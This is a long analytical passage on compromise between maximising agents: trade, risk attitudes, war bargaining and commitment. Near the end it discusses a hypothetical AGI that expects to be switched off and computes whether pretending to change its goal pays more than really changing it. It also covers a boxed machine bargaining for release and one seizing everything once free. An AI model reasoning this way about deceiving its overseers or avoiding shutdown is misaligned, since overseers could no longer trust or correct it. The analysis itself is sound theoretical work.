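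Unequal power doesn't prevent a deal either. If the paperclip maximiser has an 80 per cent chance of winning all 100 planets and 100 stars, it can expect 880 units without a deal, and the happiness maximiser can expect 220. Giving the paperclip maximiser all the planets and the happiness maximiser all the stars yields 1,000 units each, which is also the Nash bargaining solution. The stronger side gives up an expected 80 stars, worth 80 units to it, for an expected 20 planets worth 200. It would reject this deal only if its chance of winning were above about 91 per cent, and even then it could trade some of its expected stars for planets.

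### Whether advanced technology would remove the gain

A sufficiently advanced agent might be able to use energy from planets to simulate happy minds, or make steel for paperclips from stars. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) defines technological maturity as having capabilities that give close to the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature. If such control made matter and energy interchangeable, the planets and stars would be a single resource.

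The gain shrinks as each side gets better at using the resource it likes less. In the figures below, each side's preferred resource still yields 10 units.

| Yield from the less preferred kind | Even split, each side | Full swap, each side | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 550 | 1,000 | 82% |
| 5 | 750 | 1,000 | 33% |
| 9 | 950 | 1,000 | 5% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 | none |

Technology that lets a maximiser use planets and stars equally well would remove the gains from trade only if both sides had it. Suppose only the happiness maximiser has it, and each side starts with 50 planets and 50 stars. The happiness maximiser gets 10 units of value from each planet or star, while the paperclip maximiser gets 10 from each planet but only 1 from each star. This split is worth 1,000 units to the happiness maximiser and 550 to the paperclip maximiser. If the paperclip maximiser traded all its stars for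 45 planets, the totals would rise to 1,050 and 950.

The Sun contains more than 99 per cent of the solar system's mass, so a paperclip maximiser that could mine stars would probably want them more than planets. Stars are mostly hydrogen, and fusing hydrogen into iron releases energy equal to a little under 1 per cent of its mass. The happiness maximiser could take that energy and leave the iron for paperclips. If fusion is the best available source of energy, the same hydrogen serves both goals almost perfectly, and the relative yields add up to nearly 2. But if a mature technology could turn all of the hydrogen's mass into energy, fusion would give the happiness maximiser only about a hundredth of the energy it could have had. The relative yields would then add up to about 1.01, leaving almost no gain from compromise. Nobody knows whether complete conversion is practical on that scale.

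MacAskill and Moorhouse expect groups to differ in some of their preferences even at technological maturity. Some may want rocky planets where people can live, or may want to preserve beautiful regions of space. Others may care more about the solar system than about distant galaxies, or prefer to have resources sooner. They may also differ in their attitude to risks that no technology can remove, such as the risk that aliens have already settled a distant galaxy.

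Any of these differences could replace planets and stars in the example. If one side valued early resources ten times as much as late ones and the other did the reverse, the sums would be the same. But a standard paperclip maximiser doesn't care where or when its paperclips exist, and a classical utilitarian doesn't care where or when happiness exists. Two such agents can gain from compromise only if physics makes different resources useful to each of them. This fits MacAskill and Moorhouse's doubt about linear goals, which they limit to goals that don't discount the future.

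Distance could also reduce the gain, since moving goods between galaxies may take more resources than producing them locally. In a footnote to their Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that they mostly mean bargaining before anyone has settled much of space. The parties would trade claims to regions they haven't reached yet, so they wouldn't need to move goods between galaxies.

### Half for certain or a coin toss for everything

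Agents that want the same resource may still gain from dividing it if their goals aren't linear. *All About Concave and Convex Agents*, a forum post, calls an agent concave if it values each further unit of a resource less than the one before, which makes it avoid risk, and convex if it values each further unit more, which makes it seek risk. The table compares a certain half of all resources with an even chance of having everything, for three ways of valuing a share *x*.

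| Value of a share *x* | Half for certain | Even chance of everything | Certain share worth as much as the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| √*x* (concave) | 0.71 | 0.5 | 25% |
| *x* (linear) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| *x*² (convex) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 71% |

Two square-root agents would each accept a quarter of the resources, leaving half to share as a gain. Two linear agents would each need at least half, which leaves no gain to share. Two quadratic agents would each need at least 71 per cent, and no division can give both of them that much.

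In Treutlein's model, the gain from compromise depends on how value grows with resources. Agents in distant parts of the universe can't communicate, but each cares about what happens everywhere. Half the agents have one goal and half have another, and each can spend its resources on either. If value grows with the square root of resources, each agent gets 0.5 when everyone serves only their own goal and 0.71 when everyone splits their resources equally between the two, a gain of 41 per cent. If value grows with the logarithm of resources, which flattens out faster, the gain is about 70 per cent when each agent has 100 units to spend and 93 per cent when each has a billion.

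These gains shrink when agents expect few others to have the other goal. If each agent thinks only a quarter of the others do, the gain drops to about 5 per cent with square roots but is still about 30 per cent with logarithms and a billion units.

A single concave agent is enough to make a compromise worthwhile. Tomasik compares this to insurance, where the customer fears a loss but the insurer can focus on the average outcome. His egoist, who wants one immortal copy of herself, might have a 1 per cent chance of winning a million galaxies. She could give that chance to a paperclip maximiser in return for one guaranteed planet. Her chance of getting what she wants would rise from 1 to nearly 100 per cent, and the maximiser would expect to gain about 10,000 galaxies. If negotiating with every egoist separately would be impractical, Tomasik suggests that they could band together, as people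 do in group insurance plans.

### Agents that would rather gamble

Two of Tomasik's agents that value a happy brain by the square of its size would refuse to split the available matter, but they could still agree to a lottery. A reader of *All About Concave and Convex Agents* suggests that they toss a coin weighted by their relative power, with the loser handing over everything. With even odds, each agent's expected value is 0.5, the same as in an even race, so the lottery benefits them only if the race would have destroyed something.

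Two agents with increasing returns would have more to gain from a lottery if each already owned half the matter securely. Each would value its half at 0.25, and an even chance of getting everything would double that to 0.5. Two agents with square-root utility would each value their half at 0.71, so the same lottery would leave them worse off. Whether increasing returns help or hinder a deal therefore depends on what each agent would have without one.

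The post uses a story to illustrate the problem of dealing with an extremely convex agent. An AI whose utility doubles with every additional unit of resource has taken over the world, except for the townhouse of the last human, who has a bomb that would destroy the reachable universe. The AI puts its chance of seizing the house safely at 1 in 80 billion. It attacks anyway, because the house would multiply its utility by far more than 80 billion, and the attack destroys everything. Another reader points out that the human could have offered the AI a random draw with slightly better odds. If the AI won, it would get the house, and if it lost, it would shut down and give back the world. The AI should prefer this to attacking, and the human would almost certainly win.

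Another comment objects that the loser of such a draw has little reason to honour the result. The objection applies equally to the coin toss between the two brain builders. They could avoid the problem by handing control of the matter to a neutral machine before the toss, if they could find one they both trusted.

Convex and concave agents can also both gain from a deal with each other. The post describes two friends, Amicus and Vespasian, who have an even chance of receiving either 10 gold pieces each or 40 each. Suppose Amicus values the square root of his gold and Vespasian values the square of his. They agree that Vespasian will give Amicus 5 pieces if they receive 10 each, and Amicus will give Vespasian 5 if they receive 40 each. Amicus's expected value rises from 4.74 to 4.89, and Vespasian's from 850 to 1,025. A linear agent would be indifferent to the pact, but it could take either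 friend's place in it for a small fee.

The brain builder's goal may be convex only up to a certain scale. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so a signal would take at least 100,000 years to cross a brain of that size. If brains larger than a galaxy didn't work, each further galaxy would only provide another brain of the same size. The goal would then be linear in the number of galaxies, and the builder would no longer prefer a gamble to a guaranteed share equal to the gamble's average.

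### Deep ecologists and animal welfarists

In Tomasik's example, deep ecologists want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them. Both can gain from a compromise because the ecologists care more about the diversity of species than about the number of animals, and more about large, majestic animals than about termites and cockroaches.

Some of this gain arises in the same way as the gain from swapping planets for stars. If the ecologists care mostly about large animals, and the welfarists care mostly about insects because there are so many of them, each side can concede what matters less to it. That would work even if both goals were linear. The rest of the gain comes from diminishing returns, because a few herds of elephants may satisfy much of the ecologists' wish for elephants.

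Tomasik's illustrative curve, on which the ecologists score 100 − *x*²/100 when the welfarists score *x*, combines the two effects. The welfarists' first 10 points lower the ecologists' score by 1 point, the next 10 lower it by 3, and the last 10 lower it by 19.

When the welfarists have only a 20 per cent chance of winning, the product of the two sides' gains is highest when the welfarists get 33.3 points and the ecologists get 88.9, for gains of 13.3 and 8.9. From there, giving the welfarists one more point would increase their gain by 7.5 per cent and reduce the ecologists' gain by two-thirds of a point, also 7.5 per cent. Moving further in either direction would therefore lower the product.

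How far the curve bows depends on which substitutes the ecologists would accept. Tomasik suggests that some might be content with virtual wildlife, or with lifelike robot animals whose capacity to suffer switches off when a predator eats them. He admits that the robots would probably still suffer to some degree. He also cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who is glad to know there are predators in his woods even if he never sees them, and would find "robot beasties" less satisfying. If most ecologists agreed with Dennett, the welfarists could ask for fewer concessions that the ecologists would mind only a little.

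In another example from Tomasik, a company trains robots with a very effective algorithm that makes them suffer. Campaigners want the algorithm banned. The two sides agree that the company may use it only where it can show an ethics committee a clear need. The company keeps the few uses that matter most to it, and most of the suffering stops. Elsewhere, Tomasik suggests that people who want to reduce suffering could offer others stars and planets that they themselves would have had some chance of controlling, in return for switching to painless algorithms that take slightly more resources.

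### The Milky Way for people and the rest for a maximiser

The largest gains come from deals in which one side wants very little and the other's wants have no limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose such a deal, in which people with common-sense values get the Milky Way and total utilitarians get every other accessible galaxy. Suppose that 100,000 galaxies are available, that one would give the common-sense group nearly everything they want, and that this group would have a 90 per cent chance of winning a race to control them all. The utilitarians would get 10,000 galaxies on average from such a race. Under the proposed division, they would get 99,999, and the common-sense group would be almost certain to be satisfied.

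*Stratified Utopia*, an online essay by Nardo, develops this idea. Nardo calls ordinary human values, such as enjoying parties, raising children and being admired by one's peers, "mundane", and thinks that nearby resources can satisfy them almost completely. "Exotic" values, such as maximising total well-being, can always be satisfied further with more resources, wherever and whenever those resources exist. As a test, Nardo imagines learning that the universe is ten times larger than we thought, and finds that this makes no difference to the desire for weekend parties.

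Nardo sketches a plan that divides space into shells around the Earth. The innermost shell is the present world without atrocities such as factory farming and extreme poverty. Shells further out contain much longer lives, then mechanical bodies and simulated worlds, and eventually matter arranged solely to maximise welfare. Nardo prefers this to giving mundane values the first million years and exotic values everything afterwards, because under that plan somebody would eventually arrive to convert the Earth.

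Nardo supports the division with a small model. If *x* and *y* are the fractions of nearby and distant resources that go to exotic values, the two sides' utilities are

mundane = 100(1 − x) + (1 − y)

exotic = x + 100y

Splitting both nearby and distant resources evenly gives each side a utility of 50.5, and giving each side all of the kind it prefers gives each 100. Both utilities in this model are linear, so the gain comes from one side valuing nearby resources a hundred times as much as distant ones while the other has the opposite preference, as with the planets and stars. The argument in the essay's main text relies instead on mundane values needing so little.

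Neither version helps a paperclip maximiser and a happiness maximiser that both want galaxies, because one galaxy would not come close to satisfying either of them, and neither cares which galaxies it gets. If both joined the deal with equal power, people could still have the Milky Way, but the maximisers would have to divide the other 99,999 galaxies, and every extra galaxy for one would mean one fewer for the other. Nardo recognises this problem, writing that AIs built with alien goals such as making paperclips would "effectively drive up the price of the stars".

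Nardo gives the whole outcome a probability of about 5 per cent, which comes from multiplying rough estimates for four premises.

| Premise | Estimate | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Resources go to the values that care most about them | 75% | Humanity may die out before it divides anything |
| Mundane and exotic values have comparable influence | 50% | One set of values may dominate, or AIs or aliens may compete for the resources |
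| The two kinds of value still want different resources | 45% | People may come to want distant resources too |
| The division lasts | 30% | Contracts may be unenforceable, and attack may be easier than defence |

The third premise matters most for whether the two sides have anything to trade. Nardo worries that people with modest wants might tell their AIs to make as much money as possible, and that the AIs would then compete for distant galaxies. People who want to be richer than their neighbours might do the same, although Nardo expects them to compete mainly for scarce, expensive property near Earth. Competition over long periods might also favour those who plan for the distant future, leaving few people with modest wants by the time anyone divides the galaxies.

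MacAskill and Moorhouse raise a related concern about timing. People who bargain now might get most of what they want from goods that soon satisfy them. Once they are very rich, they will already have those goods, and their remaining wants may be linear. This would be true of the people in the previous section's model, who valued basic goods with diminishing returns and simulations of themselves without limit. A small share would satisfy them much more easily if they cared only about the basic goods.

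A reader objected that *Stratified Utopia* seems to start from an appealing future and then look for arguments that lead to it, and that a war over values would more likely end with one winner taking everything. Nardo accepted the first criticism and put the probability at 5 to 10 per cent. The estimates are guesses, but the arithmetic of the deal doesn't depend on them. If one side needs only one galaxy in 100,000, a linear maximiser gives up almost nothing by satisfying it.

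### Goals that value averages

Some goals need few resources but are hard for a partner to advance. Armstrong considers agents that want to raise an average, for example, almost impossible to trade with. Suppose an agent wants the highest average happiness, and there are 100 minds with a happiness of 90 each. If a partner created 1,000 more minds with a happiness of 80 each, the average would fall to about 81. A total utilitarian would count the same new minds as a gain of 80,000.

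An average happiness maximiser is hard to compensate in a trade, but it can give up a lot. If no other minds existed, a single mind as happy as possible would satisfy it completely. If it were evenly matched with a paperclip maximiser, it could offer to give up everything except the resources for that one mind, and both would gain. Paperclips feel nothing, so any number of them would leave the average unchanged. A total happiness maximiser would be a worse trading partner, because it would create as many minds as it could, and any that fell short of the best possible happiness would lower the average.

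The averager would need more resources if it also counted everyone who had ever lived. Suppose 100 billion people had lived, with an average happiness of 50 out of a possible 100. Adding 100 billion minds at 100 would raise the average to 75, and adding 900 billion would raise it to 95. Because the returns diminish, the averager would accept a modest certain share rather than gamble for everything.

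Treutlein leaves out agents that care about average well-being across the whole universe, because his model adds up what each agent contributes separately. The effect of a new mind on an average depends on all the other minds. If an agent that cares about the average were offered a thousand minds with a happiness of 80, it would have to find out how happy everyone else was before it knew whether to accept them or give something up to prevent them.

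## Paperclip and thumbtack makers who could fight

Two linear maximisers that want the same metal, and have no shared product to make from it, can still gain from a compromise if they would otherwise fight a war that destroys some of it. Scott Alexander imagines such a pair in a passage quoted in LessWrong's entry on "values handshakes", a proposed form of trade between superintelligences. Humans have built an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, aliens in the Andromeda galaxy have built one that wants to turn it into thumbtacks, and the two AIs meet. Alexander put the idea forward half in jest, in an essay speculating about the nature of God on a day that was both Passover and April Fools' Day (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2018).

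He gives several reasons for the AIs not to fight. Either might lose and disappear. Both would build weapons from resources that could have become paperclips or thumbtacks. The winner might be too weak afterwards to resist a third party, and the loser might do something terrible in its last moments, such as destroying the universe. Both AIs could also predict who would win, which would make fighting pointless.

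A linear maximiser is risk-neutral, so the chance of losing a fight shouldn't in itself deter it. The weapons, the third party and the loser's revenge matter more, because they reduce the combined number of paperclips and thumbtacks the two AIs can expect.

In a values handshake, the AIs would adopt a merged goal that reflects the strength of each. A plain weighted sum of the two items would usually lead the merged AI to make only one of them, so the goal would have to specify the mix, such as making as many sets of two paperclips and one thumbtack as possible. With 300 kg of metal and 1 kg per item, the merged AI would make 100 sets. If thumbtacks later needed only half a kilogram, it would make 120 sets, or 240 paperclips and 120 thumbtacks. A treaty that gave the paperclip maker 200 kg and the thumbtack maker 100 kg would instead produce 200 of each, so the choice between a merger and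 a treaty can matter a good deal to both.

### The cost of fighting

Political scientists have studied the same problem in wars between states. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why wars keep happening even though they are costly. Both sides would have done better to agree on the war's outcome beforehand and avoid the cost of fighting. In his example, two people can either agree how to divide $100 or fight over it at a cost of $20 each, with an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each, so both prefer any division that gives each more than $30.

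In general, if side A wins with probability *p*, and the war costs the two sides the equivalent of *c*_A and *c*_B of the prize, both prefer peace whenever A's share *x* satisfies

p − c_A < x < p + c_B

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) describes fighting as destroying a fraction *d* of the prize. The sides then expect to get *p*(1 − *d*) and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) from a war.

Suppose the paperclip maker has odds of 2 to 1 in its favour and a war would destroy a tenth of the 300 kg. The winner would get 270 kg, so the paperclip maker expects 180 paperclips from fighting and the thumbtack maker expects 90 thumbtacks. Any peaceful split that gives the paperclip maker between 180 kg and 210 kg is better for both than fighting.

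The frontier is as straight as it was when the two sides could race without loss, but the fallback now lies inside it. The range of acceptable splits is 30 kg wide at any odds, because that is how much metal the war would destroy. Under either the Nash or the Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining rule, the two sides would share this saving equally and end up with 195 kg and 105 kg. Dividing the metal in proportion to strength, 200 kg to 100 kg, also falls within the range, but it gives the paperclip maker two-thirds of the saving. If war destroyed only 1 per cent of the metal, the saving would be 3 kg, and drawing up an agreement could easily use that up.

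Fearon's result assumes that there is some true probability that each side would win, that neither side prefers a gamble to getting its average payoff for certain, and that the prize can be divided. Linear maximisers satisfy the second assumption because they value the gamble and its average equally. He then considers three explanations for why rational states fight at all: private information, an inability to make binding promises, and prizes that cannot be divided.

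### Secrets about strength

If both people in the $100 example were sure of winning, each would value the war at $80 and no division would satisfy them both. In the free race, the maximisers could not make a deal if their estimates of their own chances added up to more than 100 per cent. In a war they would lose a tenth of the metal, so their estimates can add up to as much as 111 per cent before a deal becomes impossible.

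Fearon argues that rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate, so a lasting disagreement requires one side to know something that the other doesn't and to have a reason not to share it. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its troops, and explaining the plan of attack might have spoiled it.

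Linear maximisers could face the same difficulty. Suppose the thumbtack maker may have a secret weapon that raises its chance of winning from a third to a half. It would accept 90 kg without the weapon and 135 kg with it. The paperclip maker can make one final offer. If it offers 135 kg, it keeps 165 kg for certain. If it offers 90 kg, it keeps 210 kg when there is no weapon and expects 135 kg from a war when there is one. At a 20 per cent chance of a weapon, the low offer yields 195 kg on average, so the paperclip maker will make it and accept a one-in-five risk of war. It should make the higher offer only if it thinks a weapon is more than 60 per cent likely. The thumbtack maker can't prevent the war by announcing that it has the weapon, because it would say the same without one.

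Alexander's AIs avoid this problem because they can predict the outcome. But a perfect prediction also changes what the loser can ask for. If both sides know that the paperclip maker would win, it expects 270 kg from a war and will concede at most 30 kg to avoid one. Splitting that 30 kg equally would leave the thumbtack maker with 15 kg. If both know that the thumbtack maker would win, it gets 285 kg. With odds of 2 to 1 in the paperclip maker's favour, the thumbtack maker can expect an average of 105 kg before the prediction is made, the same as it would get by bargaining in ignorance. A linear agent is therefore indifferent between bargaining before and after the prediction, as long as it hasn't already seen the result.

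Secrets are a poor explanation for long wars. According to Powell, 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, and after a few years of fighting each side usually knows a lot about the other's strength and resolve. He thinks many such wars continue because neither side can trust the other to keep a settlement.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

Fearon compares one version of this problem to two gunslingers. Each prefers peace to a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise of peace. Meeting repeatedly doesn't help, because a gunslinger who has been killed can't punish the other for breaking the promise.

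The maximisers are in this position if striking first is a large enough advantage. Suppose the paperclip maker would have a 75 per cent chance of winning if it attacked first, but only 60 per cent if the thumbtack maker did. To refrain from attacking, the paperclip maker would need at least 202.5 kg and the thumbtack maker at least 108 kg, which is 310.5 kg in total, more than the 300 kg available. If fighting would destroy a tenth of the metal, no split can keep the peace by itself once striking first raises a side's chance of winning by more than about 11 percentage points.

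A change in strength over time can have the same effect. Suppose 300 kg of metal arrives every year for ever, and a war would decide who owns all future deliveries and destroy a tenth of each. The paperclip maker's chance of winning is two-thirds this year but will be five-sixths from next year on. If the thumbtack maker attacks now, it can expect 90 kg a year. If it keeps the peace, the paperclip maker can give it at most the whole 300 kg this year. From next year, the paperclip maker will insist on at least the 225 kg it could expect from war, leaving at most 75 kg a year. By attacking, the thumbtack maker gives up 210 kg this year to gain 15 kg in every later year, and breaks even after 14 of those years. Powell shows that for sufficiently patient parties, war follows if the shift in odds multiplied by 1 − *d* exceeds *d*, the share destroyed. With a tenth destroyed, the threshold is again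 a shift of about 11 points.

Patience normally makes cooperation easier, but here it makes war more likely. A human ruler might accept a generous payment now and leave the consequences to a successor. A maximiser that values a thumbtack in a million years as much as one today would give that payment almost no weight. Fearon stresses that the declining side in such a case fights to avoid the peace it would later have to accept, even if it doesn't fear an attack.

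The rising side has an interest in preventing this, and one way is to give away some of its new strength. This is how Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation", in which states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals gain some too. Merging the two AIs would be a more thorough solution, because there would no longer be separate sides, one of which could threaten the other by growing stronger.

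A third version arises when the disputed resource makes its owner stronger, as metal does for anyone who can make weapons. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union, partly because it feared that Stalin would use them to press for more. Fearon notes that war follows only if even the smallest possible transfer causes a sudden jump in the odds of winning. The maximisers could hand over metal a gram at a time, so this problem should be less serious for them than it was for Finland.

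Powell points out that states may also prefer to fight if deterring an attack year after year would use more resources than trying to remove the threat. Suppose a war would destroy 30 kg once, while an armed peace would take 3 kg of weapons a year. After ten years, the peace would have used up as much as the war would have destroyed. A maximiser that doesn't discount the future would rather fight than stay armed indefinitely, unless both sides could disarm and each could check that the other had.

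### Prizes that nobody can divide

Some prizes seem impossible to share, such as the Spanish throne, which set off the Franco-Prussian War. Fearon accepts that this could explain a war in principle, but doubts that it often does. States can usually offer money or concessions on other issues, and they could take turns or draw lots. Mafia families, for example, have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts.

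A lottery solves the problem of indivisibility for linear maximisers. If the 300 kg were a single block that couldn't be cut, the two makers could draw lots at odds of 2 to 1 in the paperclip maker's favour. They would then expect 200 paperclips and 100 thumbtacks, instead of the 180 and 90 they expect from war. A linear agent wouldn't mind settling the matter this way, though many people would dislike deciding a sacred or constitutional question by lot.

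Powell argues more generally that a war over an indivisible prize is a lottery that also causes losses, so drawing lots at the same odds is always better for both sides. This holds even for agents that seek risk, like the brain builders who would rather toss a coin than share. War may still break out because the loser of the draw has no reason to accept the result. Indivisibility is therefore another case of promises that nobody can enforce, so it matters whether a maximiser can keep a promise.

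### Human lives against paperclips

Yudkowsky's *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a bargain that a paperclip maximiser would be tempted to break. Four billion people have a fatal disease that only "substance S" can cure. Humans can produce the substance only by working with a paperclip maximiser from another dimension, which can use the substance to make paperclips. Each side gets one chance to seize more of the substance for itself, but doing so destroys some of it. The two sides have never met and will never meet again.

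| | Humans cooperate | Humans defect |
|---|---|---|
| Maximiser cooperates | 2 billion lives saved, 2 paperclips | 3 billion lives saved, no paperclips |
| Maximiser defects | no lives saved, 3 paperclips | 1 billion lives saved, 1 paperclip |

If both cooperate, each side gets twice as much as if both defect. But whatever the other side does, defecting saves humans another billion lives or gains the maximiser another paperclip. If both reason this way, humans save one billion lives and the maximiser makes one paperclip.

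Yudkowsky chose the example because he thinks the usual story about two prisoners misleads people. Readers feel some sympathy for the other prisoner and care somewhat about fairness, so they don't really prefer to betray a partner who stays silent. In his example, hardly anyone would sacrifice a billion people for two paperclips, and the maximiser feels nothing when betrayed, so most readers can feel the temptation to defect.

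The set-up also rules out the usual ways to discourage betrayal. The two sides won't meet again, so neither can punish the other later. Humans can't offer paperclips as compensation or threaten to destroy any, because the maximiser counts only those in its own universe. An outside authority could still solve the problem by enforcing an agreement. Without one, the two sides need some reason to cooperate despite the temptation to betray each other.

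### Agents that keep their word

The philosopher David Gauthier proposed such a reason in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He contrasts two dispositions. A straight maximiser always takes the action with the best expected result, given what others do. A constrained maximiser will follow a joint plan on two conditions. First, if everyone follows it, the plan must be better for her than everyone acting separately, and about as good for her as a fair bargain. Second, she must expect to do better by following it than if everyone acted separately, so she won't cooperate with someone she expects to cheat.

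Gauthier argues that if people can see each other's dispositions, constrained maximisers do better than straight maximisers. Two constrained maximisers will cooperate in the case above and get 2 units each, counting a billion lives or one paperclip as a unit. Nobody will cooperate with a straight maximiser, so it will get 1. A constrained maximiser keeps its side of the bargain even when the other side has already delivered and nobody would ever find out if it cheated. This distinguishes it from a trader who is honest only to protect her reputation.

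The advantage depends on how easily agents can recognise each other and on how many are constrained. Suppose constrained maximisers recognise each other 90 per cent of the time and mistake straight maximisers for constrained ones 20 per cent of the time. If half the population is constrained, a constrained maximiser averages 1.35 units per meeting and a straight one 1.2. If only a tenth is constrained, the averages are 0.91 and 1.04, so straight maximisers do better. A paperclip maximiser that expected to meet mostly straight maximisers would therefore have no reason to change, even if everyone would benefit from changing together.

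In *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, Sobel (1987) objects to a step in Gauthier's argument, even assuming everyone is fully transparent. Gauthier has each person choose a disposition while treating everyone else's as fixed. But if others can see my disposition, theirs may depend on it, and Gauthier's comparison leaves out that effect.

Sobel also argues that cooperation can work without shutting out straight maximisers. His example is a prisoner's dilemma with three people, Row, Column and Level. Level is a straight maximiser who always confesses. Row and Column are constrained maximisers, and each gets 3 units if they both stay silent, compared with 2 if all three confess. If Row became a straight maximiser, Column would no longer expect to gain from silence and would confess too, leaving Row with 2. Row and Column therefore do well to keep their agreement, even though Level benefits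 from their silence and contributes nothing. Level is like a galaxy owner who lets the others provide a shared good. This kind of free riding can't happen between a single paperclip maker and a single thumbtack maker, because once one of them cheats, there is no cooperation left to benefit from.

Even if a disposition is worth acquiring, it may not be rational to act on it later. Sobel gives a parallel for desires: someone might reasonably want wealth even if she knew that only people who don't want it ever get it. Similarly, a paperclip maximiser that has already received its partner's metal still wants paperclips, and it gets more of them by cheating. To keep its word, it would have to stop being a strict maximiser before making the deal.

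### Reasoning that the other side will do the same

Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, discusses a reason to cooperate that requires neither trust nor a change of disposition. If my opponent reasons as I do, my decision to cooperate is evidence that my opponent will too. Douglas Hofstadter called this superrationality. Oesterheld applies it to distant civilisations that can never communicate, and argues that they should all maximise the same impartially weighted sum of their goals. If the goals are linear and the frontier is straight, maximising this sum may mean producing only one of the goods.

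With the lives and paperclips, cooperating is worth 2 units times the chance that the other side cooperates given that I do. Defecting is worth 1 unit plus 2 units times the chance that it cooperates given that I defect. Cooperating is therefore better only if it raises my estimate of the other side's chance of cooperating by more than 50 percentage points. Two copies of the same program could easily meet this condition. It is much less clear that a human government and a paperclip maximiser could, since they may reason very differently.

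The argument also depends on both sides choosing without knowing what the other has done. If the thumbtack maker hands over its metal first, the paperclip maker already knows that its partner cooperated, so its own choice is no longer evidence about that. In many real exchanges, one side acts first and the other sees the result, so agents that reason alike still need a way to make promises credible.

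### Changing the goal to win trust

A paperclip maximiser could try to make its promises credible by rewriting its own goal. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro suggested in 2008 that an agent might change what it wants to improve its dealings with others. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) develops the idea with a story about an artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which can reason about as many kinds of problem as a person can. It wants only paperclips, and it realises its programmers will probably switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but it knows it would break the promise once it had nothing to fear, and that they probably know this too. So it changes its goal to give equal weight to paperclips and its programmers' desires.

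Judged by its old goal, the paperclip maker does better to change. Suppose that if it only pretended to change, it would have a 20 per cent chance of escaping notice and getting all 300 kg of metal. If it did change, it would have a 90 per cent chance of surviving and would use half the metal for paperclips. It could then expect 60 kg of paperclips from pretending and 135 kg from changing. Pretending would be the better choice only if its chance of success were above 45 per cent.

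In the rest of the story, the AGI adds the flourishing of humanity to its goal and rewrites its code so that people can check it. It also makes itself strongly averse to giving in to blackmail. When it becomes strong enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to. It also spends resources searching for hidden mechanisms its earlier self might have set up to change it back.

Miller and colleagues expect an AGI to make such a change only if it expects the change to advance its old goal, it cares how other agents will treat it, and those agents can observe at least part of its goal. The last condition is the hardest to satisfy. A machine that can rewrite its goal to seem trustworthy may also be able to write a convincing imitation, and in the story the members of rival coalitions spend much of their resources on such imitations. The ability to change goals may even damage an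 honest reputation, since a partner that has kept its word for years could alter itself tomorrow.

The story ends with thousands of AGIs competing so hard that each gives up nearly all of its original goal to survive. The first AGI gives paperclips only a small percentage of its concern. This is better described as maximisers gaining cooperation by ceasing to be maximisers than as a compromise between them, because under the definition used for the other cases, each would have to keep its goal. The same is true of Alexander's merged AI.

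Miller and colleagues acknowledge that none of this applies to an AGI far stronger than any other agent. Such an AGI doesn't need to care how others treat it, so it has strong reason to keep its goal.

### Partners with nothing to offer

A paperclip maximiser cooperates only when doing so gets it more paperclips. Some people hope it would leave humanity a few stars, since very rational agents cooperate with each other. But it would defect against a partner that cooperates unconditionally, because it would get that partner's cooperation either way. It also owes nothing to the people who built it if they secured nothing in return.

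Humans have something to offer if they hold the machine in a sealed computer and can decide whether to release it. They might demand half the universe in return. Once released, the machine gets half if it is honest and everything if it cheats, so honesty is the better strategy only if people are more than twice as likely to release an honest machine as a dishonest one. If they reason that the machine looks about 50 per cent trustworthy, and that an even chance of half the universe is good enough, they will release honest and dishonest machines alike, which gives the machine no reason to be honest.

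For the bargain to work, people would have to understand the machine's reasoning well enough to tell what it would do in the distant future, even though it would have a strong interest in deceiving them. They would also have to explain precisely what they wanted done with their half. And if several groups were building such machines, another machine might offer a smaller share and get out first.

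Anyone able to check all this could perhaps build a machine whose goal was to benefit people from the start, and wouldn't need the bargain. Checking a design is often easier than inventing one, so this isn't certain, but it suggests that bargaining with a machine that has an alien goal saves less work than it seems to.

If the machine is already free, the question is how much the weaker side could gain or destroy by fighting. The figures below come from applying the model of war to 300 kg of metal.

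| Weaker side's chance of winning | Metal that a war destroys | Least the weaker side would accept | Most the stronger side would concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 10% | 90 kg | 120 kg |
| 1 in 10 | 10% | 27 kg | 57 kg |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 3 kg | 6 kg |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.03 kg | 0.06 kg |
| none | 10% | nothing | 30 kg |
| none | none | nothing | nothing |

Peace produces a gain in every row but the last, though the weaker a side is, the less it can expect. A side with no hope of winning can still ask for something if a war would be destructive, although a demand that rests only on the damage it could do comes close to extortion. If it cannot win, do damage or withhold anything the maximiser needs, the maximiser loses nothing by taking all the metal.

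The weaker side may have had much more to offer earlier. People who can still switch a machine off are like Fearon's declining state, since they can demand a great deal now but can't enforce a promise later. They would have to take their share while they were still strong, or make sure the machine's goal had really changed before they gave up the switch.

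## Goals that directly oppose each other

The paperclip and thumbtack makers conflict only because metal is limited, since neither minds how much the other makes. The same is true of an agent that makes green objects and one that makes blue objects. But an agent that wants more green objects and one that wants fewer would conflict however much material they had.

In his *Acausal trade* series, Armstrong calls two goals opposed if each agent would rather its trading partner maximised nothing than a mixture of the two goals. His agents are too far apart to use each other's materials, so an agent that wants more green objects loses nothing if its partner maximises a mixture of green and blue. At worst, the partner makes everything blue. But an agent that wants fewer green objects loses if its partner puts most of the weight on making more of them.

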